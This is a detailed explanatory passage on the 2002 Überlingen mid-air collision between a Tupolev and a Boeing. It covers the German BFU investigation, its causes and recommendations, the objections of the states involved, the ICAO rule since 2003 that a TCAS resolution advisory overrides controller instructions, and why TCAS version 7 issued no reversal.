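A witness in Überlingen who had heard explosions telephoned the BFU at 21:50, about 15 minutes after the collision. Six of the bureau's staff reached the crash sites the next day, and two others went to Zurich to work with the Swiss investigators. Germany led the investigation because the accident happened on its territory, although a Swiss centre had been controlling the aircraft. Four other states took part through accredited representatives: Russia, Switzerland, Bahrain (where the Boeing's operator held its certificate) and the United States (where the Boeing and both TCAS units came from). German law limited the inquiry to preventing future accidents and excluded questions of blame and liability.

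The wreckage was spread over about 350 square kilometres. The BFU recovered the flight recorders on the first day, but one was a spare that the Tupolev was carrying, so investigators had to search again for the one that had been running. By the fifth day they had read all of them. A Boeing 757 captain from the Bahraini team helped to transcribe the Boeing's voice recording, and Russian specialists helped with the Tupolev's. A native Russian speaker from Germany's civil aviation authority then checked the Russian transcript. All the participants approved the transcripts, so the later disputes were almost always about what the recorded words implied about the causes.

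The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer and badly damaged the Tupolev's. With the manufacturer's help, investigators identified the memory chip in the Tupolev's unit and read it out bit by bit. It held the Tupolev's heights, the distance and bearing of the Boeing, and the heights that the Boeing's transponder had reported. These data showed the vertical paths of both aircraft, but not the inner workings of the Boeing's computer. Eurocontrol's TCAS specialists ran three simulations to check the TCAS logic, using three data sources and two analysis tools. They found that both units had issued their advisories as designed, and that the first RAs would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

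The bureau's working groups wrote detailed reports on subjects such as flight operations, air traffic control, TCAS and human factors. The bureau condensed these reports for publication and left out facts that the whole team agreed were irrelevant. Bahrain later objected to how little of the human factors group's work appeared in the conclusions.

### Two immediate causes and three systemic ones

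The BFU signed its report on 19 May 2004. It named two immediate causes:

- Air traffic control did not notice in time that the aircraft were about to lose separation. It told the Tupolev to descend when it could no longer ensure the prescribed separation from the Boeing.
- The Tupolev's crew followed the order to descend, and continued to do so after TCAS advised them to climb. This manoeuvre was contrary to the RA.

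It also named three systemic causes:

- The integration of ACAS/TCAS II into aviation was insufficient and did not correspond in all points with the system's philosophy. ICAO's regulations, and as a result those of national authorities and the instructions of the manufacturer and the operators, were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".
- The management and quality assurance of the air navigation company did not ensure that controllers continuously staffed all open workstations at night.
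- The same management and quality assurance tolerated for years that only one controller worked when night traffic was light, while the other rested.

The bureau listed immediate and systemic causes without ranking them. The immediate causes were what people did or failed to do in the last minutes, while the systemic causes had existed long before and would have been present even with different pilots and a different controller on duty that night.

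The two immediate causes depend on each other. The BFU assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already ordered a descent. If the crew had climbed in response to the TCAS advisory, the controller's late order would have led to a loss of separation and an incident report rather than a collision.

Two of the three systemic causes concern the night roster. The bureau did not list the maintenance work among the immediate or systemic causes, although the work had removed the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines. It discussed the work in its findings and noted there that nobody had assessed the risks.

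### Nineteen recommendations

Of the BFU's 19 recommendations, ten went to the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Aviation, six to ICAO, two to Russia's aviation authority and one to the FAA. None went to Germany, even though the BFU had criticised the German handbook and the Air Traffic Order.

In its first recommendation, on 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow an RA whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after it. In May 2004 it added that pilots should neither begin a climb or descent against an RA nor continue one already begun. Together, these recommendations covered the Tupolev crew's situation, a descent already under way, which none of the earlier texts had expressly dealt with. The BFU also asked ICAO to move its training guidance into the PANS, to use its audits to check that crews everywhere responded to TCAS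 the same way, and to develop an automatic link that would show RAs to controllers. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol was already working on such a link but was some way from proving the technology.

The bureau recommended that Russia bring its TCAS training into line with ICAO's guidance, using simulators or interactive computer programs, and promote training in crew cooperation. It also recommended that the FAA ensure the manufacturer reworded its TCAS 2000 manual. No recommendation mentioned the Tupolev's flight manual, the most contradictory document in the case, which required crews both to carry out all the controller's instructions and never to manoeuvre against an RA. The omission fits the bureau's view that the faults in company manuals came from ICAO's texts.

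The recommendations to the Swiss regulator follow the failures in the control room closely:

| Failure on the night | What the BFU recommended |
|---|---|
| One controller working, the other resting | At least two controllers on active duty at all times, a third for approaches to Friedrichshafen, and others to cover breaks |
| Maintenance without a proper briefing or extra controllers | A written procedure with clear responsibilities, reserve staff, checklists, early notice to controllers and a well-chosen time |
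| Visual STCA off without the controller's knowledge | A warning at the workstation whenever STCA is unavailable |
| Aural STCA that sounded once, unheard | An alarm loud enough to notice, which continues until the controller acknowledges it |
| Calls from Karlsruhe that could not get through | Automatic rerouting of calls to the backup system |
| Radar picture renewed every 12 seconds | Renewal within 8 seconds |
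| No record of what the screens showed | Equipment to record and replay each controller's display |

The remaining four dealt with emergency training, refresher courses, a study of staffing needs and the company's safety management. The items in the first two rows, on staffing and maintenance planning, matter far more than some of the technical ones, which would have changed little on the night. For example, a radar picture that updated faster might have shown the Boeing's descent a few seconds earlier, but the controller had turned to the Airbus by then.

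### What changed at Skyguide

The Swiss regulator acted well before these recommendations. Swissinfo reported that in July 2002 the regulator ordered Skyguide to keep at least two controllers on duty at all times, and said it could switch off safety systems for maintenance only if it compensated, for example with extra staff. Skyguide had reduced its traffic by 20% after the collision, partly to relieve controllers under severe stress. Three weeks after the crash, it was back at 95% and said it had carried out the regulator's measures, according to Swissinfo's *Skyguide back to full capacity*.

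The July order required two controllers on duty, which left a possible loophole. Two had also been on duty on the night of the collision, but one was in the lounge. A year later, the BFU closed the loophole by recommending two controllers on active duty and additional staff for breaks. By the time the final report came out, Skyguide was using three controllers for the work.

In a comment on the accident, FlightGlobal wrote that Skyguide had a safety system but operated it piecemeal instead of as a closed loop, in which a company follows up each problem until it is solved. For example, Skyguide's 2001 policy called for assessments of new systems and of changes to existing ones, but the long break on the night shift was an old habit, so the policy would not have prompted a review of it.

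Maurer (2010), Skyguide's safety chief and a member of its executive management, later explained in *skyguide SMS @SASCON10* that assessing only changes never gives a full picture of the risk. To remedy that blind spot, Skyguide also wanted to assess each unit's existing operations and keep a register of their hazards. This is the company's own account, so it is better evidence of what Skyguide intended than of what its controllers did at night.

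Switzerland had suffered three fatal airline accidents between 1998 and 2001, near Halifax, Nassenwil and Bassersdorf. After Überlingen, there was a general perception that these accidents might have structural causes, according to *Post implementation audit of aviation safety management in Switzerland* by NLR, a Dutch aviation research institute. The transport minister, Moritz Leuenberger, commissioned NLR to evaluate Swiss aviation as a whole, and it made 28 recommendations in 2003. At the end of 2006 he asked it to check how well the authorities and companies had implemented them. NLR found that the measures were right and had been effective, but that certain areas needed further action, according to the Swiss government's *Project 'Safir' taking effect* (2007).

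NLR's verdict is the best evidence that the reforms lasted for at least four years, but NLR was judging how well the Swiss had followed its own advice. It was also assessing national safety management, so its verdict only indirectly supports the claim that night staffing at Zurich had been maintained.

### The objections of Russia, Switzerland and Bahrain

States that take part in an investigation may ask the lead investigators to publish their disagreements. The BFU printed three such statements without comment in its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. The United States pointed out only editorial mistakes, which the BFU corrected. None of the printed statements challenged the criticism of ICAO's rules.

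Russia accepted that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against the RA, but argued that they had been unable to follow it. It said that by then they were at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above them at FL 360. He had also given the wrong direction for that traffic, 2 o'clock instead of 10 o'clock.

The timing contradicts most of this argument. When the RA came at 21:34:56, the Tupolev had barely left 36,000 feet. The controller reported traffic at FL 360 16 seconds later, and the descent rates in the TCAS memory put the aircraft near 35,500 feet only about 20 seconds after the RA. The report therefore cannot explain why the crew initially rejected the RA, but it may help explain why they did not change their minds later. That still mattered, because the Tupolev would have passed several hundred feet above the Boeing if the commander had begun a normal RA climb within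 a few seconds of the report.

Russia also held that the Boeing's crew had a "real possibility to avoid collision", because they had heard three orders to the Tupolev to descend and its crew's acknowledgement. The transcript contains only two orders, followed by the traffic report. As the BFU explained, it is doubtful that the Boeing's crew took in any of this. Even if they had, acting on it would have meant abandoning their own RA, which the bureau counted as a cause of the collision when the Tupolev's crew did it.

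Switzerland wanted to add a third immediate cause, that the Tupolev had descended through FL 350, the level the controller had assigned, at about 1,900 feet per minute. The flight data support this, but the aircraft collided only 110 feet below FL 350, a distance that takes three and a half seconds to descend at that rate. The proposed cause therefore implies that the controller's order would have prevented the collision, by a margin of about 100 feet, if the crew had carried it out exactly. No controller would plan for so little separation. Adding this cause would have made two of the three immediate causes errors by the Tupolev's crew.

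Switzerland also asked the BFU to add a finding that the original RAs would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The BFU had reported this result in its account of Eurocontrol's simulations but left it out of its formal findings.

Bahrain's statement was the longest and offered no new data. It argued that the human factors group's findings should have been the sole basis for the analysis. It said the conclusions, as written, could suggest that individuals were at fault for their failures, when the environment had "conspired against them" and the system had not given them the training and support they needed. Bahrain also complained that the conclusions ignored how the Tupolev's crew had worked together before the first TCAS warning, when they knew of the other aircraft but did not form a common understanding of the need to act.

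Bahrain mainly criticised Skyguide's management. The bureau had written that the two controllers did not read the directives about the maintenance work. Bahrain thought this directed attention to the wrong people, and asked why managers who knew about the work had not briefed everyone involved. The managers could have compared the plan for that night with Skyguide's own rules for single-controller operation by day, which required the radar, communication and flight-plan systems to be working properly and the visual STCA to be available. This comparison would have shown within minutes that one controller was not enough. Bahrain wanted the systemic causes to include the failure to assess the risks of that particular night, to keep both controllers at work, and to train them in fallback mode.

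Each of the three statements would have shifted some responsibility away from the state's own people or towards another party. Bahrain had the easiest position because the BFU had already cleared the Boeing's crew. Bahrain's argument is still the strongest of the three, since it rests on facts the BFU had established.

### Other ways of drawing the chain

Seven months later, Chris Johnson reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In his *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, he matched each of the 19 recommendations to the causes it was supposed to address. Most fitted, but the recommendations on recording sound and screens did not, because they addressed problems the investigators had met in their own work. The recommendations on planning maintenance and on backup telephones also matched no listed cause. Either the bureau had recommended these two measures without enough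 evidence, or its list of causes was incomplete. Its own findings on the telephones and the missing risk assessment suggest that the list was incomplete.

Johnson then extended the BFU's summary of events, which starts at 21:21:50 with the Boeing's first call to Zurich and has columns only for the two cockpits. He added a column for the control room and began at 17:50, when the controllers reported for duty, though he later thought that even this was too late. He arranged the events in a chart of causal factors and asked whether the accident could have been avoided without each one. This led him back to the preparation of the maintenance work.

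Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, concentrated on TCAS. In *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, he argues that the accident exposed many problems in the system's design and use. Soon after the crash he suggested that the controller's "2 o'clock" had led the Tupolev's crew to believe there was a third aircraft that their TCAS was not showing. If so, the crew had a reason to doubt an RA computed for only two aircraft. Ladkin thinks the final report confirmed his conjecture. It did confirm that the controller gave the wrong direction, but the transcript does not mention a third aircraft, and the copilot told the instructor that the traffic was on the left. Like Russia's argument, the conjecture also cannot explain the crew's first decision, because they made it before the controller said "2 o'clock".

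In his group's method, Why-Because Analysis, the analyst checks whether each event would have happened without the earlier event linked to it, and draws the results as a graph. Two such analyses of Überlingen exist. Christina Junge presented hers in February 2004, using information from professional contacts, and Jörn Stuphorn and Jan Sanders based theirs on the final report. Ladkin notes that they differ somewhat. Analysts can apply the same strict test and still get different results, because they have to decide which facts to include.

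*Linate and Überlingen* traces the causes furthest back. It compares the collision with the 2001 runway accident at Milan's Linate airport and finds that the Swiss and Italian governments were both struggling to reconcile market economics with very high levels of safety. The Swiss state had begun to withdraw from air traffic management in the 1980s and early 1990s, and wanted airlines and airports, rather than taxpayers, to pay for the service.

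One fact, that the Tupolev was descending when it should have been climbing, shows how much depends on where an analyst looks:

| Analysis | What it emphasises about the descent | Who carries the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland's proposed cause | It continued below FL 350 | Crew |
| BFU, second immediate cause | It continued after the RA | Crew |
| Russia's statement | The controller misreported the traffic | Controller |
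| Johnson | The order came late because nobody had assessed the maintenance work | Company |
| BFU, first systemic cause | The rules did not clearly put the RA first | Rule-makers |

These accounts can all be true at once. Asking whether the accident would have happened without a given factor shows whether that factor was a cause, but not how much it contributed. The answers also become less certain for factors further back in the chain of events. The aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other if the Tupolev had levelled off at FL 350. One can only guess whether a clearer ICAO rule would have made the instructor climb, and the captain over Suruga Bay had disregarded an RA even though his company required him to follow it unless he thought that unsafe.

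More remote causes are less certain, but they are still worth including in an investigation meant to prevent accidents because, unlike the last three seconds of one descent, a rule or a roster affects thousands of other flights. The unassessed maintenance work belonged on the list of causes because it deprived the controller of the visual STCA, the warning most likely to have prevented the collision, and because any control centre can switch off its equipment without thinking through the consequences.

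## The rule since 2003 that the advisory comes first, and its limits

In November 2003, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004), ICAO amended PANS-OPS to require pilots to follow an RA immediately, even when a controller tells them to do something else. The change tightened the chapter on ACAS that the BFU criticised, before the bureau signed its report in May 2004.

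The Japanese near-collision prompted these changes. ICAO wrote to its member states on 30 August 2002, giving the Japanese report of 12 July as its reason and mentioning the German collision only as an investigation still under way. It asked states to make sure that airlines included RA procedures in their manuals, crew training and proficiency checks. It also announced that its Air Navigation Commission would review Japan's recommendations at a session starting on 7 October. The BFU issued its first recommendation six days before that session. But ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a paper for an air navigation conference, still presented the changes as a response to the Japanese report.

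ICAO changed two documents. On 13 March 2003 its Council adopted a new Standard in Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft. The Standard required airlines' operations manuals to include instructions and training requirements for ACAS from 27 November 2003. The instructions to pilots went into PANS-OPS, in a change that Eurocontrol (2003) identifies as Amendment 12.

ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2018), the current edition of PANS-OPS, explains that ICAO only recommends these procedures to states. They apply only as far as each state enforces them, and a state that departs from them has no treaty obligation to notify ICAO. The Annex 6 Standard does bind states, but it refers to PANS-OPS only in a note. It requires a manual to have instructions on ACAS without specifying their content, so even the Tupolev's contradictory manual might have met the requirement.

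### What pilots must do

The 2003 text, in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, gives a pilot who receives an RA eight duties:

1. Follow the RA immediately, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aeroplane.
2. Follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre.
3. Do not manoeuvre in the opposite sense.
4. Notify the controller as soon as workload permits.
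5. Comply promptly if the RA changes.
6. Change the flight path no more than the RA requires.
7. Return promptly to the clearance when the conflict is over.
8. Tell the controller when returning to it.

ICAO's exception to the first duty is narrower than the one in the Japan Airlines rule of 2001. It applies only if complying would actually endanger the aircraft, whereas the Japan Airlines rule excused a pilot who *considered* it unsafe to comply. A captain still has to judge the danger in seconds, so the difference in wording probably matters more to people who write manuals and review incidents than to the crew.

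The second duty settles the question the Tupolev's crew faced, and it applies whether the controller's instruction comes before or after the RA. A note to the third duty also covers a descent already under way, warning that manoeuvres "or lack of manoeuvres" that produce a vertical rate opposite to the RA could cause a collision. Under the 1997 training objectives, a pilot who rejected an RA had only to avoid *changing* his vertical speed in the wrong direction. The current training guidance requires him to avoid ending up with a vertical rate opposite to the RA, so a pilot who is descending when the RA is to climb must at least stop descending.

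The duties have hardly changed since 2003. Under the current text, pilots no longer have to report every RA, only those that make them deviate from their clearance. The text also allows for aircraft that can follow an RA on autopilot, and their crews have the same reporting duties. When ICAO prepared to admit ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems, it saw no need to amend PANS-OPS, because ACAS X displays its advisories the same way TCAS does.

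These duties are law in the European Union. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's copy of the rule in the Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA), repeats the eight duties almost word for word. It also requires crews to keep TCAS in the mode that produces RAs, except when an abnormal procedure or the aircraft's performance calls for TAs only, or when the rules allow the aircraft to fly with TCAS out of order.

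American law reaches a similar result through a regulation and FAA guidance. The regulation, 14 CFR 91.123, prohibits pilots from deviating from a clearance but makes an exception for a response to an RA. It permits the deviation without requiring it, and the instruction to respond comes from the guidance. FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) describes the guidance in AC 120-55B, the circular of 2001, as similar to ICAO's. However, the circular makes an exception for a crew that has the other aircraft in sight, which ICAO and the EU do not. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the RA, and that what he sees may mislead him, particularly at night.

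EASA found that some crews read their manuals as allowing them to disregard an RA because of what they saw. It reminded them that the European rule applies in all classes of airspace and in good visibility as well as in cloud. The European version is easier to defend because both encounters in this history involved pilots who saw the other aircraft and misjudged its path, and the one over Suruga Bay happened in daylight.

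| | ICAO | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA conflicts with the controller | Follow the RA | Follow the RA | Regulation permits the deviation; guidance tells pilots to respond |
| Reasons not to follow | Danger to the aeroplane | Danger to the aircraft | Danger; in AC 120-55B also a definite sighting with assured separation |
| Status of the pilot's duty | Recommended to states | Binding regulation | Advisory circular |

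### What the controller must not do

The controller's duties begin when the pilot reports the RA. Under SERA.11014, the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". PANS-ATM had a similar rule in 2002, but it applied when the pilot reported a manoeuvre rather than an RA, and it required the controller to give traffic information as appropriate. The European rule omits that requirement. Traffic information can do harm if it is wrong, as the Zurich controller's "2 o'clock" was.

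Responsibility for separation follows a different timetable. According to the UK CAA text, the controller stops being responsible for separating the aircraft from others directly affected by the manoeuvre as soon as it leaves its clearance to comply with the RA, or when the pilot reports the RA. This can happen before the controller knows about it. Responsibility resumes in one of two ways:

- The crew reports that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, and the controller acknowledges this.
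- The crew reports that it is returning to its clearance, the controller acknowledges this and issues a different clearance, and the crew acknowledges that one.

"Clear of conflict" therefore allows the controller to give instructions again but does not by itself restore responsibility for separation. For a short period, the controller directs an aircraft without yet being responsible for keeping it apart from the traffic that the manoeuvre affected.

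The FAA describes the interval differently. Under its bulletin, the controller remains responsible for assisting the deviating aircraft, as requested, until the pilot has reported that the conflict is over and the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude, or until the crew has acknowledged alternative instructions. The FAA's handbook for controllers, Order 7110.65, also suspends responsibility for standard separation during the manoeuvre, but it bars only instructions contrary to the RA that the crew has reported. An American controller may therefore have more room to turn an aircraft away from other traffic while it climbs or descends.

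SKYbrary's *ACAS*, a guidance page on an aviation safety website, tells controllers to expect aircraft to climb or descend without warning and pilots to report late, because flying the aircraft comes before talking on the radio. A controller who sees an unexplained change of level may therefore be seeing a response to an RA that the pilot has not yet reported. Sometimes only one of the two aircraft receives an RA.

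Pilots' reports of an advisory need to be short and unmistakable. At Überlingen the Boeing's crew tried to report a "TCAS descent", with both pilots speaking at once. Eurocontrol (2007) collected other examples of poor phrasing, including "We had a TCAS" and "We have it on TCAS". The three main calls in the revised phraseology are "TCAS RA", to report that the aircraft is deviating; "unable, TCAS RA", to reject an instruction that conflicts with the advisory; and "clear of conflict", to announce the return to the clearance. The controller answers the first two with "roger". Pilots no longer state the direction of the manoeuvre, which PANS-OPS required in 2003. The call is therefore quicker, but the controller has less to tell other aircraft.

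Eurocontrol also describes an encounter in which the system worked. An Airbus A320 and a Boeing 737 received RAs while the controller was giving instructions, including an order to climb immediately. Both crews followed their RAs and reported them, and the controller only acknowledged the reports. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 NM apart. The encounter shows how little the controller needs to do, although a bulletin that teaches the procedure will naturally choose a successful case.

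The controller's part of the rule would have changed nothing on the night of 1 July 2002, because the Zurich controller heard no RA report. It would not have stopped him from repeating his order to the Tupolev at 21:35:03. The Boeing's crew did report their RA, but only after both aircraft had been descending for some 20 seconds, and he missed the call. The Tupolev's crew would still have had to reject the order to prevent the collision. Replying "unable, TCAS RA" would have told both the controller and the Boeing's crew why.

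### Where the precedence ends

Until TCAS issues an RA, the controller's instructions stand. PANS-OPS forbids manoeuvres in response to a TA alone. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes crews who ignored assigned headings or vertical rates after a TA, or after seeing traffic on the display, and calls their manoeuvres unnecessary. Eurocontrol's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016) says that a crew may reduce its vertical speed if the traffic is at the level next to the crew's cleared level.

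Under today's rules, the Tupolev's instructor would therefore have been right to order the descent at 21:34:54, but not to continue it after the RA came at 21:34:56.

This change of obligation in mid-manoeuvre makes the encounter a useful test for automatic monitoring. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, wrote ICAO's procedures as logical formulas with time limits and built software that checks radio calls, surveillance data and onboard observations against them. In a reconstruction of Überlingen, the software identified the same deviations as the investigators, and did so before impact. An earlier order binds the crew until the RA comes, but once the RA is active it overrides earlier and later orders alike. Luvini and colleagues are therefore slightly misleading when they explain that the governing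 obligation depends on whether each instruction came before or after the RA became active.

The RA overrides only the part of an instruction that conflicts with it. An earlier EU rule for airlines, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ACAS Regulation and Procedures*, limited the conflict to the "vertical element" of the instruction. Under ICAO's training guidance, pilots should also comply with the clearance where they can, for example by levelling off at the assigned altitude if the RA only requires them to reduce their climb. A pilot who is climbing for an RA can usually still follow an instruction to turn.

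Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority over an RA. The 1997 objectives had mentioned only the last two. During a wind shear or ground proximity warning, TCAS automatically switches to TA-only mode and suppresses its voice announcements until ten seconds after the warning ends. This makes the priority of those two warnings largely automatic. ICAO describes no such switch for a stall warning, so the pilots have to apply that priority themselves.

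The Japan Airlines captain had been afraid that he could not climb safely at 37,000 feet, but a fear of stalling is not the same as a stall warning. Current training guidance deals with a similar problem. If an aircraft at its maximum altitude cannot reach the climb rate that TCAS calls for, the pilot should still climb as far as the aircraft's performance allows. The corresponding item in the 1997 objectives told pilots that TCAS could issue a "climb" at the aircraft's ceiling, but not how to respond.

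The captain's general discretion is the most awkward limit on the rule. PANS-OPS still contains the sentence on "best judgement and full authority" that the BFU criticised, which applies to all eight duties. In Europe, UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* similarly keeps the captain responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. Read alone, either clause could justify following the controller over the advisory.

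The current rules leave less room than the old text did, because their specific duties settle the question that PANS-OPS once left open. ICAO's training guidance still requires airlines, rather than crews, to specify when an RA need not be followed. The clause is better read as covering situations that nobody foresaw. A contrary order from a controller is no longer one of them, though ICAO could have made that clearer by rewriting the clause.

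### Near the ground

TCAS withdraws its advisories in stages as an aircraft approaches the ground. Each of the heights in ICAO's training guidance has a tolerance of 100 feet either way:

| Height above ground | What TCAS no longer issues below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 ft | "Increase descent" RAs |
| 1,100 ft | "Descend" RAs |
| 1,000 ft | All RAs |
| 500 ft | All voice announcements, including those for TAs |

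The first two limits exist because an aircraft told to descend near the ground could hit it. Below 1,000 feet TCAS can still issue a TA, but the Flight Safety Foundation gives the warning time there as only 20 seconds, compared with 48 at cruising levels. The crew receives no TCAS instruction that could take precedence over the controller's.

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided in this zone, about 300 feet above the Potomac River, as the jet approached Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. The preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records that the jet's TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. No RA could follow at that height. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they had the jet in sight and would keep clear of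 it visually.

In its first recommendations, in March 2025, the NTSB urged the FAA to close the part of the helicopter route below the runway's approach path whenever that runway was in use, and to provide an alternative. A helicopter flying there at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below an approaching jet. In January 2026 the board placed most of the blame on the FAA, for locating the route so close to the approach path and for relying too much on pilots to keep apart by eye.

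TCAS worked as designed, and both crews could have obeyed every rule on RAs and still collided. Below 1,000 feet, safety depends on routes, controllers and pilots' eyesight. At Überlingen, controllers and eyesight had failed before the RAs came.

### Missing and false targets

TCAS can also issue only a TA, not an RA, if the other aircraft's transponder does not report altitude. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off or sends only an identity code. It ignores aircraft that are climbing or descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and it shuts down if it loses data from its own aircraft's transponder, barometric altimeter or radio altimeter. In all these cases the controller may be the only one who can give an instruction, so a crew without an RA should not assume that an instruction is unnecessary.

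The opposite problem, an unnecessary RA, is more common. TCAS tracks how fast another aircraft is climbing but has no information about where it will level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is 500 feet below its assigned level, with another aircraft flying level 1,000 feet above that level. The climbing aircraft is 30 seconds from the other's altitude. At cruising levels, that is close enough to trigger an RA, even though the autopilot is about to level the aircraft off. ICAO cites data from 2001 in which encounters of this type caused up to 70% of RAs.

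The crew of the level aircraft must follow the RA anyway, because they cannot know whether the other aircraft will level off. If a third aircraft is above them, their climb can bring them too close to it. ICAO concluded that further changes to ACAS could not remove these RAs without an unacceptable loss of protection. It therefore advises pilots who know of traffic at the next level to climb or descend at less than 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet.

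In March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National received TCAS warnings about aircraft that did not exist, and some broke off their approaches. Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing later that month that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the warnings by testing counter-drone equipment on frequencies close to those of TCAS, despite objections from the FAA. His explanation is plausible, since TCAS relies on radio replies and interference could create a false target, but it comes from a politician, not a technical investigation.

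PANS-OPS has no exception for an RA that a crew suspects is false. Seeing no other aircraft is weak evidence that an RA is false, because pilots often fail to see real traffic, and a crew that stops to check uses up the few seconds allowed for a response. A crew that follows a false RA usually changes altitude by a few hundred feet and, near an airport, has to make a second approach. But the pilot is still responsible for avoiding the ground and any other aircraft, and a false "descend" at 1,200 feet leaves little height in which to do so.

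## The change to the TCAS reversal logic

The rule that pilots must follow an RA works only as long as the RA is right. The Boeing's crew followed theirs, but within about ten seconds the Tupolev was below them, and they would have been safer climbing. TCAS II version 7 could reverse an RA in such a situation. At Überlingen, the reversal would have been "climb, climb now" for the Boeing and "descend, descend now" for the Tupolev, but neither unit issued one. Eurocontrol's analysts had found the weakness in the reversal logic about two years before the collision.

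### Why version 7 seldom reversed

The previous version of the software, 6.04a, did not allow reversals when both aircraft had TCAS. Version 7 introduced them for encounters in which the first RA had become the wrong one, particularly because a pilot was not following it, according to Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, a study for Eurocontrol. The BFU lists four conditions for a reversal:

- The predicted distance at the CPA must be greater in the new direction than in the original one, and more than 100 feet.
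- The aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds must have passed since the first RA.
- At least four seconds must remain before the calculated collision.

The designers wanted reversals to be rare so that pilots would keep trusting the system. A reversal also takes time, because a crew that has begun to descend must stop the descent before it can climb.

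One of Chabert's simulations shows how a reversal can do harm even when both crews comply. An aircraft climbing fast towards another is levelling off when TCAS issues an RA to keep climbing. Version 7 reverses the RA just as the pilot starts to climb again, and the two aircraft pass within 100 feet. Without the reversal, they would have been more than 400 feet apart.

Version 7 also limited which unit could start a reversal when both aircraft had TCAS. Only the unit with the lower Mode S address could do so, and the other could only follow. The Tupolev had the lower address, so only its unit could start a reversal, but its crew was disregarding that unit's instructions.

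### The condition that failed

The two time limits allowed a reversal from 21:35:05 to 21:35:28. During those 23 seconds, a reversal also required the Tupolev to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing.

The heights in the Tupolev's TCAS memory cannot settle whether it was. The computer stored each height rounded down to a multiple of 128 feet, so the difference between two stored heights can be wrong by almost 128 feet either way. That is more than the limit itself. The stored vertical speeds, which come from 25-foot steps, are more useful. Adding up the differences between the two descent rates gives the change in relative height:

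$$h(t) = h_0 - \sum \frac{(d_T - d_B)\,\Delta t}{60}$$

Here $h$ is the Tupolev's height above the Boeing in feet, and $h_0$ is that height at the first RA. $d_T$ and $d_B$ are the average descent rates of the Tupolev and the Boeing over each interval, in feet per minute, and $\Delta t$ is the interval's length, usually two seconds. Between 21:35:02 and 21:35:04, for example, the Tupolev descended an average of 700 feet per minute faster than the Boeing, so its height above the Boeing fell by 23 feet.

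In the transponder reports, the Tupolev was one or two 25-foot steps above the Boeing at the start. The table gives the result for each case.

| Time | Tupolev's relative height change since the RA | Height above Boeing, starting at +50 ft | Height above Boeing, starting at +25 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:56 | 0 ft | +50 ft | +25 ft |
| 21:35:04 | −58 ft | −8 ft | −33 ft |
| 21:35:10 | −100 ft | −50 ft | −75 ft |
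| 21:35:16 | −121 ft | −71 ft | −96 ft |
| 21:35:22 | −98 ft | −48 ft | −73 ft |
| 21:35:27 | −58 ft | −8 ft | −33 ft |
| 21:35:31 | −22 ft | +28 ft | +3 ft |

The Tupolev did not get 100 feet below the Boeing in either case, so the second condition failed. The BFU says only that the conditions for a reversal were not met and does not name the one that failed. With the smaller starting difference, the margin is only four feet. This is well within the error of the calculation, because the stored data can be out by a second, or about 12 feet at the greatest difference in descent rates. The calculation does end with the Tupolev slightly higher than the Boeing, as the damage to the Boeing's fin shows it was.

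It is less clear whether the aircraft met the first condition, because Chabert describes the test differently from the BFU. In his account, the existing RA had to be heading for less than its target vertical distance (600 feet at this height), and the reversed RA had to produce some distance in the right direction. Version 7 also calculated the result of the existing RA as if its own crew were following it. By a rough calculation for 21:35:16, the Tupolev would have passed 300 to 500 feet above the Boeing if its crew had begun to climb then, but only about 120 feet below it if they had kept descending. These figures would allow a reversal under Chabert's version of the test but not under the BFU's.

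The Boeing's "increase descent" advisory, which the two TCAS units had not coordinated, also kept the aircraft close together. If the Boeing had kept descending at 1,500 feet per minute and the Tupolev had flown as it did, the Tupolev would have been more than 100 feet below the Boeing by about 21:35:17 and would have passed about 250 feet below it, even without a reversal. The Boeing's captain could not have known this and was right to follow the advisory.

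### A weakness known since 2000

A Eurocontrol project monitoring version 7 identified the problem in early 2000 and labelled it SA01. The analysts described two aircraft converging at the same level, one of which receives a "climb" RA but descends on a controller's late instruction. If the other aircraft follows its "descend" RA, the two stay close in height and TCAS reverses the RAs late or not at all.

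This was almost exactly what happened at Überlingen. Chabert also counts the near-collision over Suruga Bay as an SA01 event, along with encounters in Belgium, France and Germany between July 2001 and March 2002. In the Belgian case, an aircraft climbed through its assigned level towards another at FL 280. Its crew then descended against a "climb" RA while the other crew followed a "descend" RA. When the analysts ran the radar data through version 7, the reversal came one second before the CPA, with the aircraft 108 feet apart vertically.

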